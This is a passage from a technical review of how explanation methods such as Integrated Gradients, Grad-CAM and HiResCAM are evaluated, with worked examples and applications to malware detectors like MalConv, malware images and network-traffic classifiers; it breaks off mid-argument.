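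Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. They are certainly not sufficient, because a map of noise passes them. Whether they are necessary depends on how the user runs them. A map that hardly changes when only the last layers are randomised may be correct, but a map that stays the same when all the trained weights are randomised needs an explanation, such as a digit that fills the picture.

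### Changing the class

A quicker check keeps the network the same and changes the class whose output the method explains. For a picture of a dog and a cat, the "dog" map and the "cat" map should differ if the network uses different parts of the picture for each class. Kavak and Wachinger included a check of this kind among their nine metrics.

Attention rollout necessarily fails a test of whether scores depend on the class, because its calculation doesn't use the class. It still did far better than a random order on the deletion test in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, so a method can find parts of an input that matter to a network without showing which class they support.

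In a classifier with two classes, the probability of "benign" is 1 minus the probability of "malicious". By linearity, Integrated Gradients therefore gives each part of the input scores of equal size and opposite sign for the two probabilities. Heatmaps of absolute values drop the sign, so they would be identical for the two classes, and a user might wrongly conclude that the method ignores the class.

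### Deletion and insertion

The deletion and insertion tests remove or restore parts of the input in order of their scores and record the output after each step. The usual summary is the area under the curve of these outputs, which is the curve's average height. A good ranking gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

Suppose a picture has four patches, A to D. The output is 0.1 when all of them are missing. It rises by 0.8 if A or B is present, with no further gain from having both, and by 0.1 if C is present. D has no effect. The curves for two rankings are:

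| Test and ranking | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A B C D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Deletion, A C D B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.84 |
| Insertion, A B C D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Insertion, A C D B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.86 |

A random order averages 0.72 on both tests. The ranking A C D B does worse than random on deletion but better than A B C D on insertion. The output stays high until both A and B are deleted, so a ranking needs both near the top to score well on deletion, but only one of them to score well on insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.375 for A B C D and 0.025 for A C D B. This score favors A B C D but doesn't show that the two tests disagree.

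Both tests use only the order of the scores. Scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1 would give the same curves as 4, 3, 2 and 1, so a good result is no evidence that the sizes of the scores are right.

The area also means little without a random order for comparison. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Grad-CAM beat a random order by only 0.012 on a ResNet. Two more ResNets, trained from different random starting points, gave deletion areas of 0.485 and 0.512, so the variation between training runs was larger than Grad-CAM's advantage. The size of the removed parts also matters. *NObSP* (2026) removes whole regions when it tests class activation maps, on the grounds that removing single pixels doesn't suit such coarse maps.

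### When the altered input is the problem

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how badly altered pictures can distort a test when they are unlike the training data. They used a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes and removed patches in four ways. Three methods replaced the patches with a very dark value, a very bright value or the scan's own lowest value. Attention masking instead stops the transformer from reading the patches at all. The deletion areas, for which lower is better, included:

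| Order of removal | Very dark | Very bright | Scan's lowest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout adds gradients to attention rollout so that the map depends on the class. With very dark patches, the scores for all four patch orders were within 0.012 of one another. A classifier that guesses among three classes has an average confidence of 0.333, so the dark patches probably ruined the prediction almost immediately, wherever they were. With attention masking, the best orders beat the random one by 0.176.

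The results support the conclusion that, with some ways of removing patches, a method can barely be distinguished from chance. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the experimenter removes the patches. That claim is too strong for the top two methods, because their confidence intervals overlap in every column.

Grad-CAM clearly beat HiResCAM under attention masking. The proof for HiResCAM doesn't cover this network, in which a second transformer combines the slices of the scan after the layers that produce their features. Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Averaging raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. Much of Grad-CAM's success therefore came from information about the class. They did not test Integrated Gradients.

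### ROAR and ROAD

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", removes the highest-scored pixels from every training and test picture, then trains a new network on the altered pictures so that such inputs are familiar to it. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried information needed for the task. Poolpol and colleagues note that in the original experiments several attribution methods did little better than random rankings.

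However, ROAR measures the accuracy of the retrained network rather than the original. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal and the original network computes 2x₁. The correct attribution gives x₁ all the credit. If the experimenter removes x₁ and retrains, the new network can use x₂ and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would give a low score to an attribution that was correct for the original network. ROAR is better suited to finding which features a task needs than to explaining a classifier already in use. It also takes a lot of computation, since each method and each fraction of removed pixels needs its own training run.

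ROAD keeps the original network and replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so the altered pictures look more like ordinary ones. *H-Sets* (2026) uses it instead of the deletion and insertion tests for this reason, and instead of ROAR to avoid retraining. Its summary score is the sum of the falls in output after each of L removal steps, divided by L + 1. The outputs in the four-patch example give 2.6/5 = 0.52 for the order A B C D and 1.1/5 = 0.22 for A C D B.

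ROAD also addresses the problem that the outline of the removed area can reveal the class. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the hole is shaped like a bird, and a network may still recognise it. ROAD makes the outline harder to see by blending the hole into its surroundings. Kim and Lee ran ROAD on ImageNet photographs for this reason, in addition to ROAR on a smaller dataset. But a good ROAD score supports claims only about replacing pixels with their surroundings, and the same ranking may score worse in a test that paints the pixels black.

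### Networks with a known answer

When an attribution looks wrong, the method may have failed or the network may rely on something strange. Researchers can rule out the second possibility by building the network themselves. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did this in part when they blocked the bottom of the picture. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) went further in *WOMBAT* and set all the weights of 14 graph networks by hand. A graph network passes messages between connected items, here the atoms of a molecule. Each network outputs 1 if a molecule contains a particular group of atoms, called a motif, and 0 otherwise. None made a mistake on millions of real molecules.

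Matuszek and colleagues took the atoms of the motif as the correct answer and counted a method as perfect on a network if it scored every motif atom above every other atom in every molecule tested. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zeros, was perfect on 11 of the 14 networks, more than any of the six other methods. When the networks ended in a step that takes a maximum, Integrated Gradients was perfect on only one, partly because gradients then reach just one copy of a motif that occurs several times.

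The failures on Pattern 4 are instructive. This motif includes a nitrogen atom, and the network has separate calculations for nitrogens with three carbon neighbours and with four. The message from each neighbour is a product of three values, which describe the two atoms and the bond between them. At position α on the path from the baseline, each value is α, so four neighbours send messages that add up to 4α³. The network counts them with

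ReLU(4α³ − 3)

This is 0 until α reaches about 0.91. In one molecule where Integrated Gradients failed, the fourth carbon was not part of the motif. Removing that carbon completely leaves the output at 1, because the calculation for three neighbours then applies. Near the end of the path, though, increasing it slightly raises the count and, through later layers, the output. Integrated Gradients adds up these slopes and scored the carbon above two atoms that do belong to the motif. Such errors occurred in about 15% of molecules for Pattern 4, but in only two molecules for Pattern 5.

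The high score is wrong in the change sense, since removing the carbon has no effect. It is more defensible in the location sense, because the network did count the carbon while computing its answer. Integrated Gradients gave the carbon a high score because of how the network responds to fractions of atoms, which no molecule contains.

Matuszek and colleagues then deliberately made this problem worse by building two networks for Pattern 12 that give the same predictions for real molecules, one of which also performs redundant calculations on neighbouring atoms. Integrated Gradients was perfect on the ordinary network but spread its scores beyond the motif on the one with redundant calculations. This is consistent with implementation invariance, which applies only if two networks agree on every input, including the fractional atoms along the path. But it shows that the axiom offers less protection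 than it seems to, because people don't normally check whether two networks agree on inputs that can't exist.

Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT as a ranking, and they don't claim that trained networks often behave this way. A perfect result also depends only on the order of the scores, so it shows that some cut-off separates the motif from the rest, but a user who doesn't already know which part is the motif wouldn't know where to put the cut-off.

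### Why the rankings disagree

Binder and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients does better than guided backpropagation when they randomise weights, but clearly worse when they cover parts of the picture with a blurred copy. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) reports a similar split for networks that label every pixel of a picture. A method based on altering regions did best on the deletion test, but a gradient method did best on the insertion test, which tended to favour broader maps.

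Such reversals can occur without any flaw in the experiment, as shown by three criteria that Shanklin and colleagues compare. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output predicted from the scores and the actual change. Comprehensiveness is the fall in output when the top-scored parts are deleted, and sufficiency is the fall when only those parts are kept. An example is the model 3x₁ + 2x₂ at the point (1, 1), with infidelity measured by removing one input at a time and only the highest-scored input counted as the top part.

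| Scores for x₁ and x₂ | Infidelity (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 and 2.5 | 0.305 | 2 | 3 |
| 30 and 0 | 366.5 | 3 | 2 |

The first explanation gets the sizes nearly right but the order wrong, while the second ranks the right input first but gives it an absurd score. An engineer who wants to know how much the output will fall should prefer the first, and one who can change only a single input should prefer the second. Shanklin and colleagues argue that users have to justify a criterion by what they take the explanation to mean. That seems a better basis for choosing than a method's average rank over several metrics, which would not distinguish between these two needs.

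### Overlap with a drawn object

Many papers also report how well a map overlaps with a box or outline that a person drew around the object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* acknowledges that such outlines are only a proxy, because nobody can draw the evidence a network relies on. A faithful map for the network that recognises trains by their tracks would therefore score badly. An edge detector may trace the train well even though it doesn't use the classifier.

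The MRI scans illustrate the difference between overlap and the change sense. In the malignant scan shown by Poolpol and colleagues, every class-specific method highlighted the tumour, but over the whole test set their deletion areas under attention masking ranged from 0.336 to 0.447. Overlap is useful when the user wants to find the object, or already trusts the map and wants to check whether the network uses the regions a doctor would.

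### Manipulation and stability

People can manipulate explanations. Poolpol and colleagues cite work in which imperceptible changes to a picture altered its heatmap, and Bhusal and colleagues note that the predicted label can stay the same. A heatmap isn't reliable evidence when someone with a stake in the result controls the input or the network, even if the method passed every test on ordinary data.

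Some researchers respond with a mathematical limit on how far the scores can move. For a model with one layer, f(x) = H(w·x), Bhusal and colleagues prove that moving the input from x to x′ changes the Integrated Gradients scores by at most

(S × ‖w‖ + ½ × K × ‖w‖² × ‖x − u‖) × ‖x′ − x‖

where u is the baseline, S is the steepest slope of H and K is its greatest curvature. Take the earlier one-layer model with weights 1 and 3, input (1, 3), a baseline of zero and a sigmoid output. For a sigmoid, S is 0.25 and K is about 0.096, so moving the input by 0.01 can change the scores by at most 0.023. Raising x₁ by 0.01 actually changes them by about 0.0006. The limit is correct but very loose here, and the proof doesn't extend to networks with many layers.

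Training can also make maps more stable. Bhusal and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains networks on pictures altered to fool them. The maps became sparser and changed less when the pictures were noisy. But accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at least 10 percentage points on all three datasets, and a second measure of stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the logits, got worse. Smoothing the feature maps during training recovered some of that loss, though for Integrated Gradients the measure remained slightly worse than with normal training. Like any retraining, this can't help explain a classifier already in use.

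Certificates based on randomised smoothing do apply to large networks. The method in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of the input, computes a map for each and labels each pixel as important or unimportant by how often it ranks near the top. The certificate guarantees, with high probability, that a pixel's label stays the same for any change to the input below a stated size. It covers the smoothed map, which may differ from the analyst's original heatmap. It also doesn't establish that the pixels labelled important affect the output, since a method that always highlighted the centre of the picture would get a perfect certificate for every network.

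## Using the methods on binary executables

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs, in which a pixel's value is a quantity. An executable file is a sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, but the numbers act as labels. In the machine code of an ordinary Windows PC, byte 116 can mean "jump if two values were equal" and byte 117 can mean "jump if they were not". Neighbouring numbers can thus have opposite meanings, and no byte lies half-way between them. In text, the same two bytes stand for the letters t and u.

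Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, point out that programs vary in length, up to millions of bytes, and that most of their contents can sit almost anywhere in the file. In the Windows format, Portable Executable (PE), only the old MS-DOS header has a fixed place, at the start. It ends with a pointer to the PE header, which gives the positions of the sections holding code, data and resources such as icons. A developer can reorder the sections, or the functions within the code, without changing what the program does. So the 40,000th byte of one file has no particular relation to the 40,000th byte of another.

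### How MalConv turns bytes into a score

Raff and colleagues built MalConv, a malware detector that reads the raw bytes. It works as follows:

1. Cut longer files to 2 MB and pad shorter ones with the value 256, which is not a real byte.
2. Replace each value with its embedding, here a list of eight numbers that the network learned in training.
3. Apply 128 filters to the embeddings, in separate windows of 500 bytes. A second set of filters acts as a gate and scales each result by a number between 0 and 1.
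4. For each filter, keep only the largest value from the whole file.
5. Pass these 128 values through fully connected layers to get the probability that the file is malware.

The description of the padding rule comes from a later paper, *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019). The embeddings let the network represent bytes that behave alike with similar vectors, whatever their numeric values. After training on about two million files, MalConv reached a balanced accuracy of 94.0% on one test set and 90.9% on another. Balanced accuracy gives the malicious and benign classes equal weight.

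Raff and colleagues take the largest value in step 4 because an informative feature may occur only once in a file, and averaging would dilute it. As a result, at most 128 windows supply the values that reach the last layers. Together they cover at most 64,000 bytes, or about 3% of a 2 MB file. The plain gradient is 0 for all other bytes. Integrated Gradients can still give some of them a nonzero score, because other windows may hold the largest value earlier on the path.

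To see what MalConv relied on, Raff and colleagues adapted CAM to mark one window per filter. In 224 test files, 61% of the windows marked as evidence of malware were in the PE header and 13% were in sections of code. For windows marked as benign, the figures were 58% and 15%. Raff and colleagues conclude that MalConv uses more kinds of information than older models based on short byte sequences, which took nearly all their information from the header. That is plausible, but the percentages don't measure how strongly each window affected the output. The proof that CAM is exact also doesn't apply to MalConv, because it requires averaging followed by one fully connected layer, while MalConv takes a maximum and has more than one such layer.

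### Integrated Gradients on embeddings

Looking up a byte's embedding is not differentiable, as *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) notes, so there is no gradient with respect to the byte itself. Analysts instead run Integrated Gradients on the embeddings and combine the results for each byte.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. Let a byte's embedding be (2, −1), the baseline's be (0, 1), and the average slopes along the path be 3 and 1. The two numbers' scores are 2 × 3 = 6 and −2 × 1 = −2, and the byte's score is their sum, 4. By completeness, the scores of all the bytes add up to the output for the file minus the output for the baseline.

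Demetrio and colleagues averaged the eight scores for each byte instead of adding them. This doesn't change the sign of any byte's score or the ranking of the bytes, but the total is then one-eighth of the change in output, so anyone checking completeness has to multiply by eight first.

Halfway along the path in the example, the embedding is (1, 0), which may not correspond to any byte. The scores still add up to the correct total, but the individual scores depend partly on how the network responds to inputs that no file can contain. Matuszek and colleagues found that fractional atoms caused such errors in their graph networks, and the axioms do not rule out the same errors with fractional bytes.

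### An empty file or a file of zeros

Demetrio and colleagues wanted a baseline that had no content of its own and gave an output close to 0. They considered a file filled with zero bytes and an empty file, which for MalConv consists entirely of the padding value. Both are uniform, but MalConv gave the file of zeros a 20% probability of being malware, so they chose the empty file.

The choice of baseline affects both the total of the scores and which bytes can have a nonzero score. If MalConv gives a file a probability of 0.95, the scores add up to about 0.95 against the empty file and 0.75 against the file of zeros. With zeros as the baseline, every zero byte in the program would also score 0, as black pixels do against a black image, and programs contain long runs of zeros. With the empty file, the padding at the end scores 0 instead. This seems better, but an analyst then can't use the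 scores to find out whether the network responds to a file's length.

When the baseline is an empty file, a byte's score compares having that byte with having no byte there. It does not compare malware with harmless programs.

### What MalConv gave weight to

Demetrio and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a public version of MalConv that reads 1 MB. In one malware sample, the method gave scores to many bytes of the MS-DOS header, some for malware and some against. Modern Windows uses only the letters MZ at the start of that header and the pointer to the PE header. The researchers also added up the scores within each part of the file. The main code section had a large share, but the COFF and optional headers, which belong to the PE header and tell Windows how to load the program, outweighed the other parts.

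They conclude from this that the network had learned a spurious correlation. In their summary they go further and say that MalConv learned nothing meaningful from the code and data sections, which doesn't fit the large share of the attribution that went to code. The scores they show also appear to come from a single program.

The choice of baseline weakens the evidence about the MS-DOS header. Demetrio and colleagues say that apart from the two useful values, its bytes are the same in every Windows executable. A linear detector might add 2 to the logit if those bytes are present and 3 if the file contains a certain suspicious string. With an empty file as the baseline, the header would correctly score 2 in every program, malicious or benign, so it couldn't help the detector tell them apart. The evidence about the PE header is more convincing because its values vary. A network that read only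 part of that header reached a balanced accuracy of 90.8% on one of Raff and colleagues' test sets. Headers therefore contained evidence of whether those files were malicious, even if it had little to do with what the malware does when it runs.

The accuracy of the scores is also unclear. Demetrio and colleagues repeat the usual advice to take 20 to 300 steps, but they don't report how many they used or how far the sum of the scores was from the change in the model's output between the baseline and the file. Their version of MalConv takes each filter's largest value over about 2,100 windows, so the gradient can jump whenever a different window has the largest value.

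Researchers have also used attributions to help malware evade detectors, so people who run detectors have a reason to look for such weaknesses before attackers do.

### A comparison of methods in security

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six explanation methods on four systems, none of which reads Windows executables. The closest is DAMD, a convolutional network that detects malicious Android apps from their bytecode, the instructions the phone runs. Like MalConv, it starts with an embedding layer. Its training and test data came from 863 benign and 1,260 malicious apps, some with more than 500,000 instructions.

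Warnecke and colleagues replaced the highest-scored instructions with a "no operation" instruction and tracked the classifier's output, as in a deletion test. They also ran each method several times on the same app and compared the 50 highest-scored instructions from each run.

| Method | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.499 | 1.000 | 0.69 |
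| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.013 |
| Plain gradient | 0.858 | 1.000 | 0.011 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.040 | 0.74 |
| SHAP | 0.966 | 0.007 | 4.5 |
| LEMNA | 0.983 | 0.016 | 690 |

LIME and LEMNA fit simple models to the network's outputs for randomly altered copies of the input. Two runs had almost nothing in common, which is not surprising with only 500 altered copies and hundreds of thousands of instructions. The gap between Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient is more informative. Removing an instruction is a large change, and the plain gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

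The replacement was a good choice because "no operation" is a real instruction, whereas a grey patch in a photograph may be unlike anything in the training data. However, thousands of "no operation" instructions in a row are still unusual. The comparison also has no random-order baseline, so we can't tell how far 0.499 is from chance.

Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation for security systems in general. They did not test Grad-CAM because they wanted methods that apply to every common type of network, including recurrent ones. Their criteria include "completeness", by which they mean that a method returns a usable explanation for every input, not that its scores add up. They rated all six methods as weak on robustness to deliberate manipulation.

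Reading the highlighted instructions also showed that, in every sample of the GoldDream malware family, the top-scored sequence was the same and belonged to a function that intercepts text messages and phone calls. This is better evidence of a sensible detector than anything in the MalConv study, because an analyst can say what the highlighted code does. In other systems, the highlights exposed artefacts. For example, a detector of malicious PDFs relied on the number of trailer sections, which has no obvious connection with security.

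*SoK* (2022) reached a similar conclusion about three security applications. Methods such as Integrated Gradients did well in measurements, but people had difficulty acting on the explanations. There is still little evidence about Windows programs. Manthena, Shajarian and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis*, found that most research on explaining malware detectors concerned Android. Detectors are also moving from convolutional networks to transformers that read raw bytes, as *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes. Integrated Gradients works the same way on a transformer's embeddings, but the proofs about HiResCAM cover only convolutional networks.

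### Where a highlight is in a picture of a file

Many researchers convert the file to an image so that they can use networks designed for photographs. The simplest method turns each byte into a grey pixel and starts a new row after a fixed number of bytes, such as 224. With rows of that length, the pixel to the right of a byte is the next byte in the file, but the pixel below it is the byte 224 places later. A 3-by-3 filter therefore covers three runs of three bytes, spread over a stretch of 451 bytes.

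Raff and colleagues decided against representing malware as images, arguing that this imposes patterns the file does not have. In an image 224 pixels wide, bytes 224 places apart are neighbours only because someone chose that width. They also object that shrinking the image to fit a network blends neighbouring byte values, which are labels and have no meaningful average.

The same geometry makes heatmaps hard to read. Suppose that a network's last feature maps have 7 by 7 positions for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Each position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which in the file is 32 runs of 32 bytes, spread over almost 7,000 bytes. The positions to its left and right correspond to the bytes between those runs. A highlight's horizontal position therefore does very little to identify which part of the file it marks. Its vertical position helps more, but only coarsely. If the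 picture holds a whole 1 MB file, one row of the heatmap covers about 150,000 bytes.

Other ways of drawing a file as an image give positions entirely different meanings. Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, compared eight such methods on 1,000 files from each of 17 malware families. They drew only the first 50,176 bytes of each file, so the maps could not highlight any later bytes. For each method, they trained MobileNetV2, a small image network, to identify a file's malware family. They computed Grad-CAM maps and ran deletion and insertion tests on 200 files. They also added slight noise to 50 images and measured the rank correlation between the original and new maps.

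| Drawing | What a position stands for | Accuracy | Insertion minus deletion | Correlation after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey pixels, in rows | Place in the file | 0.592 | 0.056 | 0.934 |
| Byte types, in rows | Place in the file | 0.536 | 0.118 | 0.944 |
| Byte types, Hilbert curve | Place along the curve | 0.433 | 0.053 | 0.917 |
| Entropy, Hilbert curve | Place along the curve | 0.688 | 0.121 | 0.818 |
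| Entropy and byte types, Hilbert curve | Place along the curve | 0.532 | 0.095 | 0.889 |
| Byte pairs, square grid | Two consecutive byte values | 0.601 | 0.106 | 0.835 |
| Byte pairs, polar grid | Two consecutive byte values | 0.609 | 0.229 | 0.687 |
| Spiral | How informative another classifier found the byte | 0.489 | 0.081 | 0.547 |

A Hilbert curve is a folded line that fills a square. Placing bytes along it keeps nearby bytes closer together than placing them in rows. Entropy measures how unpredictable a stretch of bytes is, and is high in compressed or encrypted parts. In the images of byte pairs, each pixel shows how often one byte value follows another anywhere in the bytes used to make the image. An analyst can learn from a highlight that a certain pair mattered, but not where it occurs in the program. Blanking part of such an image also doesn't correspond to removing any particular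 part of the program.

Bhavikatti and Stamp conclude that accuracy and faithfulness do not go together, partly because they rank the polar drawing seventh for accuracy. In their own results it was second, and the rank correlation between accuracy and faithfulness is 0.79. They also describe the rankings for stability and faithfulness as nearly the inverse of each other, but that correlation is only −0.33. Eight drawings are too few for either correlation to be strong evidence.

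The tests are hard to interpret. A random guess among 17 families has a 0.059 probability of being right, and the areas under the deletion curves ranged from 0.059 to 0.102, so covering even a small part of the image must have ruined most predictions, as the dark patches did in Poolpol and colleagues' scans. Bhavikatti and Stamp don't report results for deleting pixels in random order, which would show how much of the drop came from choosing the right pixels.

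They also used the heatmaps to train further classifiers, and the best combination reached an accuracy of 0.777, compared with 0.751 earlier. But they had computed each heatmap for the file's true family, so the new classifiers' inputs already depended on the correct label. This makes the improvement doubtful.

### Identical maps without a guarantee

Bhavikatti and Stamp compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on the same network and found that the maps differed by an average of 0.00000004 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute the small difference to the small size of the last feature maps, 7 by 7, and say this is consistent with the theory in the HiResCAM paper.

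Draelos and Carin's theory gives a different reason. The network averages each feature map before doing anything else with it, so Grad-CAM's own averaging changes nothing, however many positions the maps have. The tiny differences are probably rounding errors.

An analyst shouldn't take this agreement as reassurance, because both methods can be wrong in the same way. After the averaging, this network has two fully connected layers with a ReLU between them, and the HiResCAM proof covers only networks with one. Both methods were wrong for the function ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(2 − a), for example. Let a now be the average of the feature map (4, 2), which is 3. The output is 1 and the gradient is 1/2 at each position, so both methods give scores of 2 and 1. Setting the first position to 0 lowers the average to 1 but leaves the output at 1, even though this position has the higher score. Setting the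 second to 0 lowers the average to 2 and the output to 0.

Bhavikatti and Stamp say HiResCAM guarantees that positive evidence from any position contributes to the map, but they do not mention the condition on the final layers.

### Tracing highlights back to sections

In *Through the Static*, Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025) went further in connecting heatmaps with the underlying files. They rebuilt six published networks and trained them on three collections of malware images: MalImg, Big2015 and their own VX-Zoo, which has 15 families. For each family, they averaged the 7 by 7 maps and looked up the highlighted areas in the binary.

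For the Elkern family, the maps highlighted the top of the picture, where the PE header is, and an area near the end. In the area near the end, the researchers found resources with text strings that identify programs written in Delphi, a programming tool. For Expiro, the highlighted area led them to the end of a compressed section and a distinctive run of repeated bytes. For Vtflooder, the highlighted area fell between two sections, which they could not readily explain.

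These are useful leads for someone writing a signature, and Brosolo and colleagues say that the maps saved them laborious analysis. They didn't rerun the networks with those bytes altered, so the claim that the networks relied on those strings is untested. A mark left by a programming tool may also identify a family well even though it isn't malicious and appears in many harmless programs.

Brosolo and colleagues ran one quantitative comparison. They merged the maps of two networks into a mask, covered the areas with low scores, and trained a vision transformer on the masked images. The figures below are for the better of two pairs of networks. They are F1 scores, which account for both false alarms and missed cases.

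| Collection | No mask | HiResCAM mask | Grad-CAM mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big2015 | 0.803 | 0.892 | 0.836 |
| MalImg | 0.929 | 0.953 | 0.923 |
| VX-Zoo | 0.871 | 0.892 | 0.871 |

Brosolo and colleagues conclude that HiResCAM is the superior method for explaining malware pictures. Its masks were clearly more useful here, but the test measures what helps a new network learn, not what the original networks computed. The outlines of the masks may also have given the transformer a clue to the malware family, a problem that ROAD is designed to reduce. Both Grad-CAM masks did worse than the unmasked pictures on MalImg, although Brosolo and colleagues write that every mask did better.

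ResNet50 and DenseNet121 normally have the CAM architecture, in which Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer. On VX-Zoo, however, Brosolo and colleagues measured a similarity between these two networks' maps of 3.357 with Grad-CAM and 2.925 with HiResCAM, so at least one of the networks must have given different maps under the two methods. Perhaps it had non-standard final layers, or the two calculations differed in some other way. Brosolo and colleagues cite the HiResCAM proof but don't report checking its conditions for any of their six networks. The usual form of VGG16, another of the six, doesn't meet them.

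### A guaranteed map of something unclear

The conditions of the proof do seem to hold for the network that Ebrahimi, Jureček and Stamp used in *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification* (2026). They used ResNet18 and report adapting its last layer only to the number of classes, so it should still have the CAM architecture. HiResCAM is then exact at the last convolutional layer. They chose HiResCAM to avoid Grad-CAM's averaging, but Grad-CAM would have given the same maps in this network.

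Ebrahimi and colleagues used the maps to choose which parts of the training pictures to cover. Covering random squares often helps image networks because it stops them from depending too much on one area. The researchers compared covering random squares, squares with low HiResCAM scores, squares with high scores, and nothing. They ran each condition from three random starting points, on grey pictures from the same 17 malware families and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs.

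For photographs, covering low-scored areas slightly improved accuracy in several settings, and covering high-scored areas consistently lowered it. For malware, every kind of covering lowered average accuracy. Covering high-scored squares generally lowered it more than covering random ones, while covering low-scored squares sometimes lowered it slightly less and sometimes slightly more. So the high scores probably marked areas useful for learning the malware families, but the low scores did not reliably mark areas the network could do without.

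Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that a highlight in a malware picture may reflect the layout of the bytes, padding, or an artefact of how the picture was drawn. The HiResCAM proof can't rule these out, because it establishes only what each position in the last feature maps added to the logit. If a network recognises a malware family by its padding, a correct map will highlight the padding.

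## Using the methods on network traffic

The first bytes of a packet, the unit in which networks send data, follow a layout set by the network protocol. Because the protocol determines which bytes hold the sender's address, the receiver's address and so on, an analyst can often tell what a highlighted header byte means. This is harder in an executable, where the byte at a given position can be almost anything. The main difficulty with traffic is that Integrated Gradients collects gradients at inputs that break the rules traffic records have to follow.

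### What one score refers to

Mu, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Novel Byte-Level Flow-to-Image Encoding Method for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that most intrusion detectors learn from tables. Each row describes a flow, which is the packets in one exchange between two endpoints. The columns hold values such as the flow's duration, number of packets and protocol. An Integrated Gradients score therefore applies to one column of one flow. It can't identify a particular packet, because the table holds only values for the flow as a whole.

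Mu and colleagues turn each row into a colour picture so that convolutional networks can make better use of it. They report accuracy gains of up to 15.6% on one dataset and 3.5% on another. But a Grad-CAM map of such a picture would be hard to read. They write each continuous value as a four-byte number and pack the bytes into pixels one after another, so one position on a coarse map can cover several unrelated columns. The individual bytes also don't always rise with the value. The number 1 becomes 63, 128, 0, 0 and the number 2 becomes 64, 0, 0, 0, so the second byte falls from 128 to 0 when the value doubles.

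Other classifiers take the packet itself as input. *Deep Packet* (2017) uses a one-dimensional convolutional network, whose filters slide along the packet's bytes. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026), Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues describe how they later added class activation maps to such a network. Each position on the map corresponds to a run of consecutive bytes, which avoids the odd geometry of executables displayed as images. Whether the map is exact still depends on the layers that follow the last feature maps.

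Transformers process traffic as tokens. In *Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification*, Ponraj, Durairajan and Wang (2025) give each byte an embedding, as MalConv does, so each score refers to one byte. Their method multiplies each embedding by a number between 0 and 1 and searches for the numbers that best preserve the prediction. This is neither Integrated Gradients nor Grad-CAM, but it also feeds the network fractions of byte embeddings. Cherepanov's group had published activation maps of packets in 2022, although Ponraj and colleagues describe their own work as pioneering the explanation of deep traffic classifiers.

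The fourth form is a graph. In *XG-NID*, Farrukh, Wali and colleagues (2024) represent a flow as one node with 76 statistics, plus one node for each of up to 20 packets. Each packet node holds 1,500 payload bytes, and the links between consecutive packets hold the time between them. Integrated Gradients can assign a score to a statistic, a byte or a link attribute.

The default baseline in this system is zero, so real zero bytes and the zeros that pad short packets all score 0. The bytes enter the network as numbers, so the path from the baseline to a character passes through the values of other characters. The letter N is byte 78, and halfway along the path it becomes 39, an apostrophe. Attackers often use apostrophes in SQL injection, which inserts database commands into text sent to a website.

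Farrukh and colleagues pass the scores to a language model, which writes an explanation for the analyst. The prompt begins with the predicted class, so the language model could write a convincing account of that attack even if the scores were wrong.

### A flow that is half TCP and half UDP

TCP and UDP are the two main protocols for carrying data between programs on the internet, and a flow uses one or the other. Detectors usually store the protocol in separate columns, with 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. If t is the TCP column and u is the UDP column, a TCP flow has (t, u) = (1, 0) and a UDP flow has (0, 1).

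Suppose we explain a TCP flow with a UDP flow as the baseline. At position α on the straight path between them, the TCP and UDP indicators are (t, u) = (α, 1 − α). Halfway along, the flow is half TCP and half UDP, which no real flow can be.

Two detectors can agree on every real flow and still get different scores because of what they do there:

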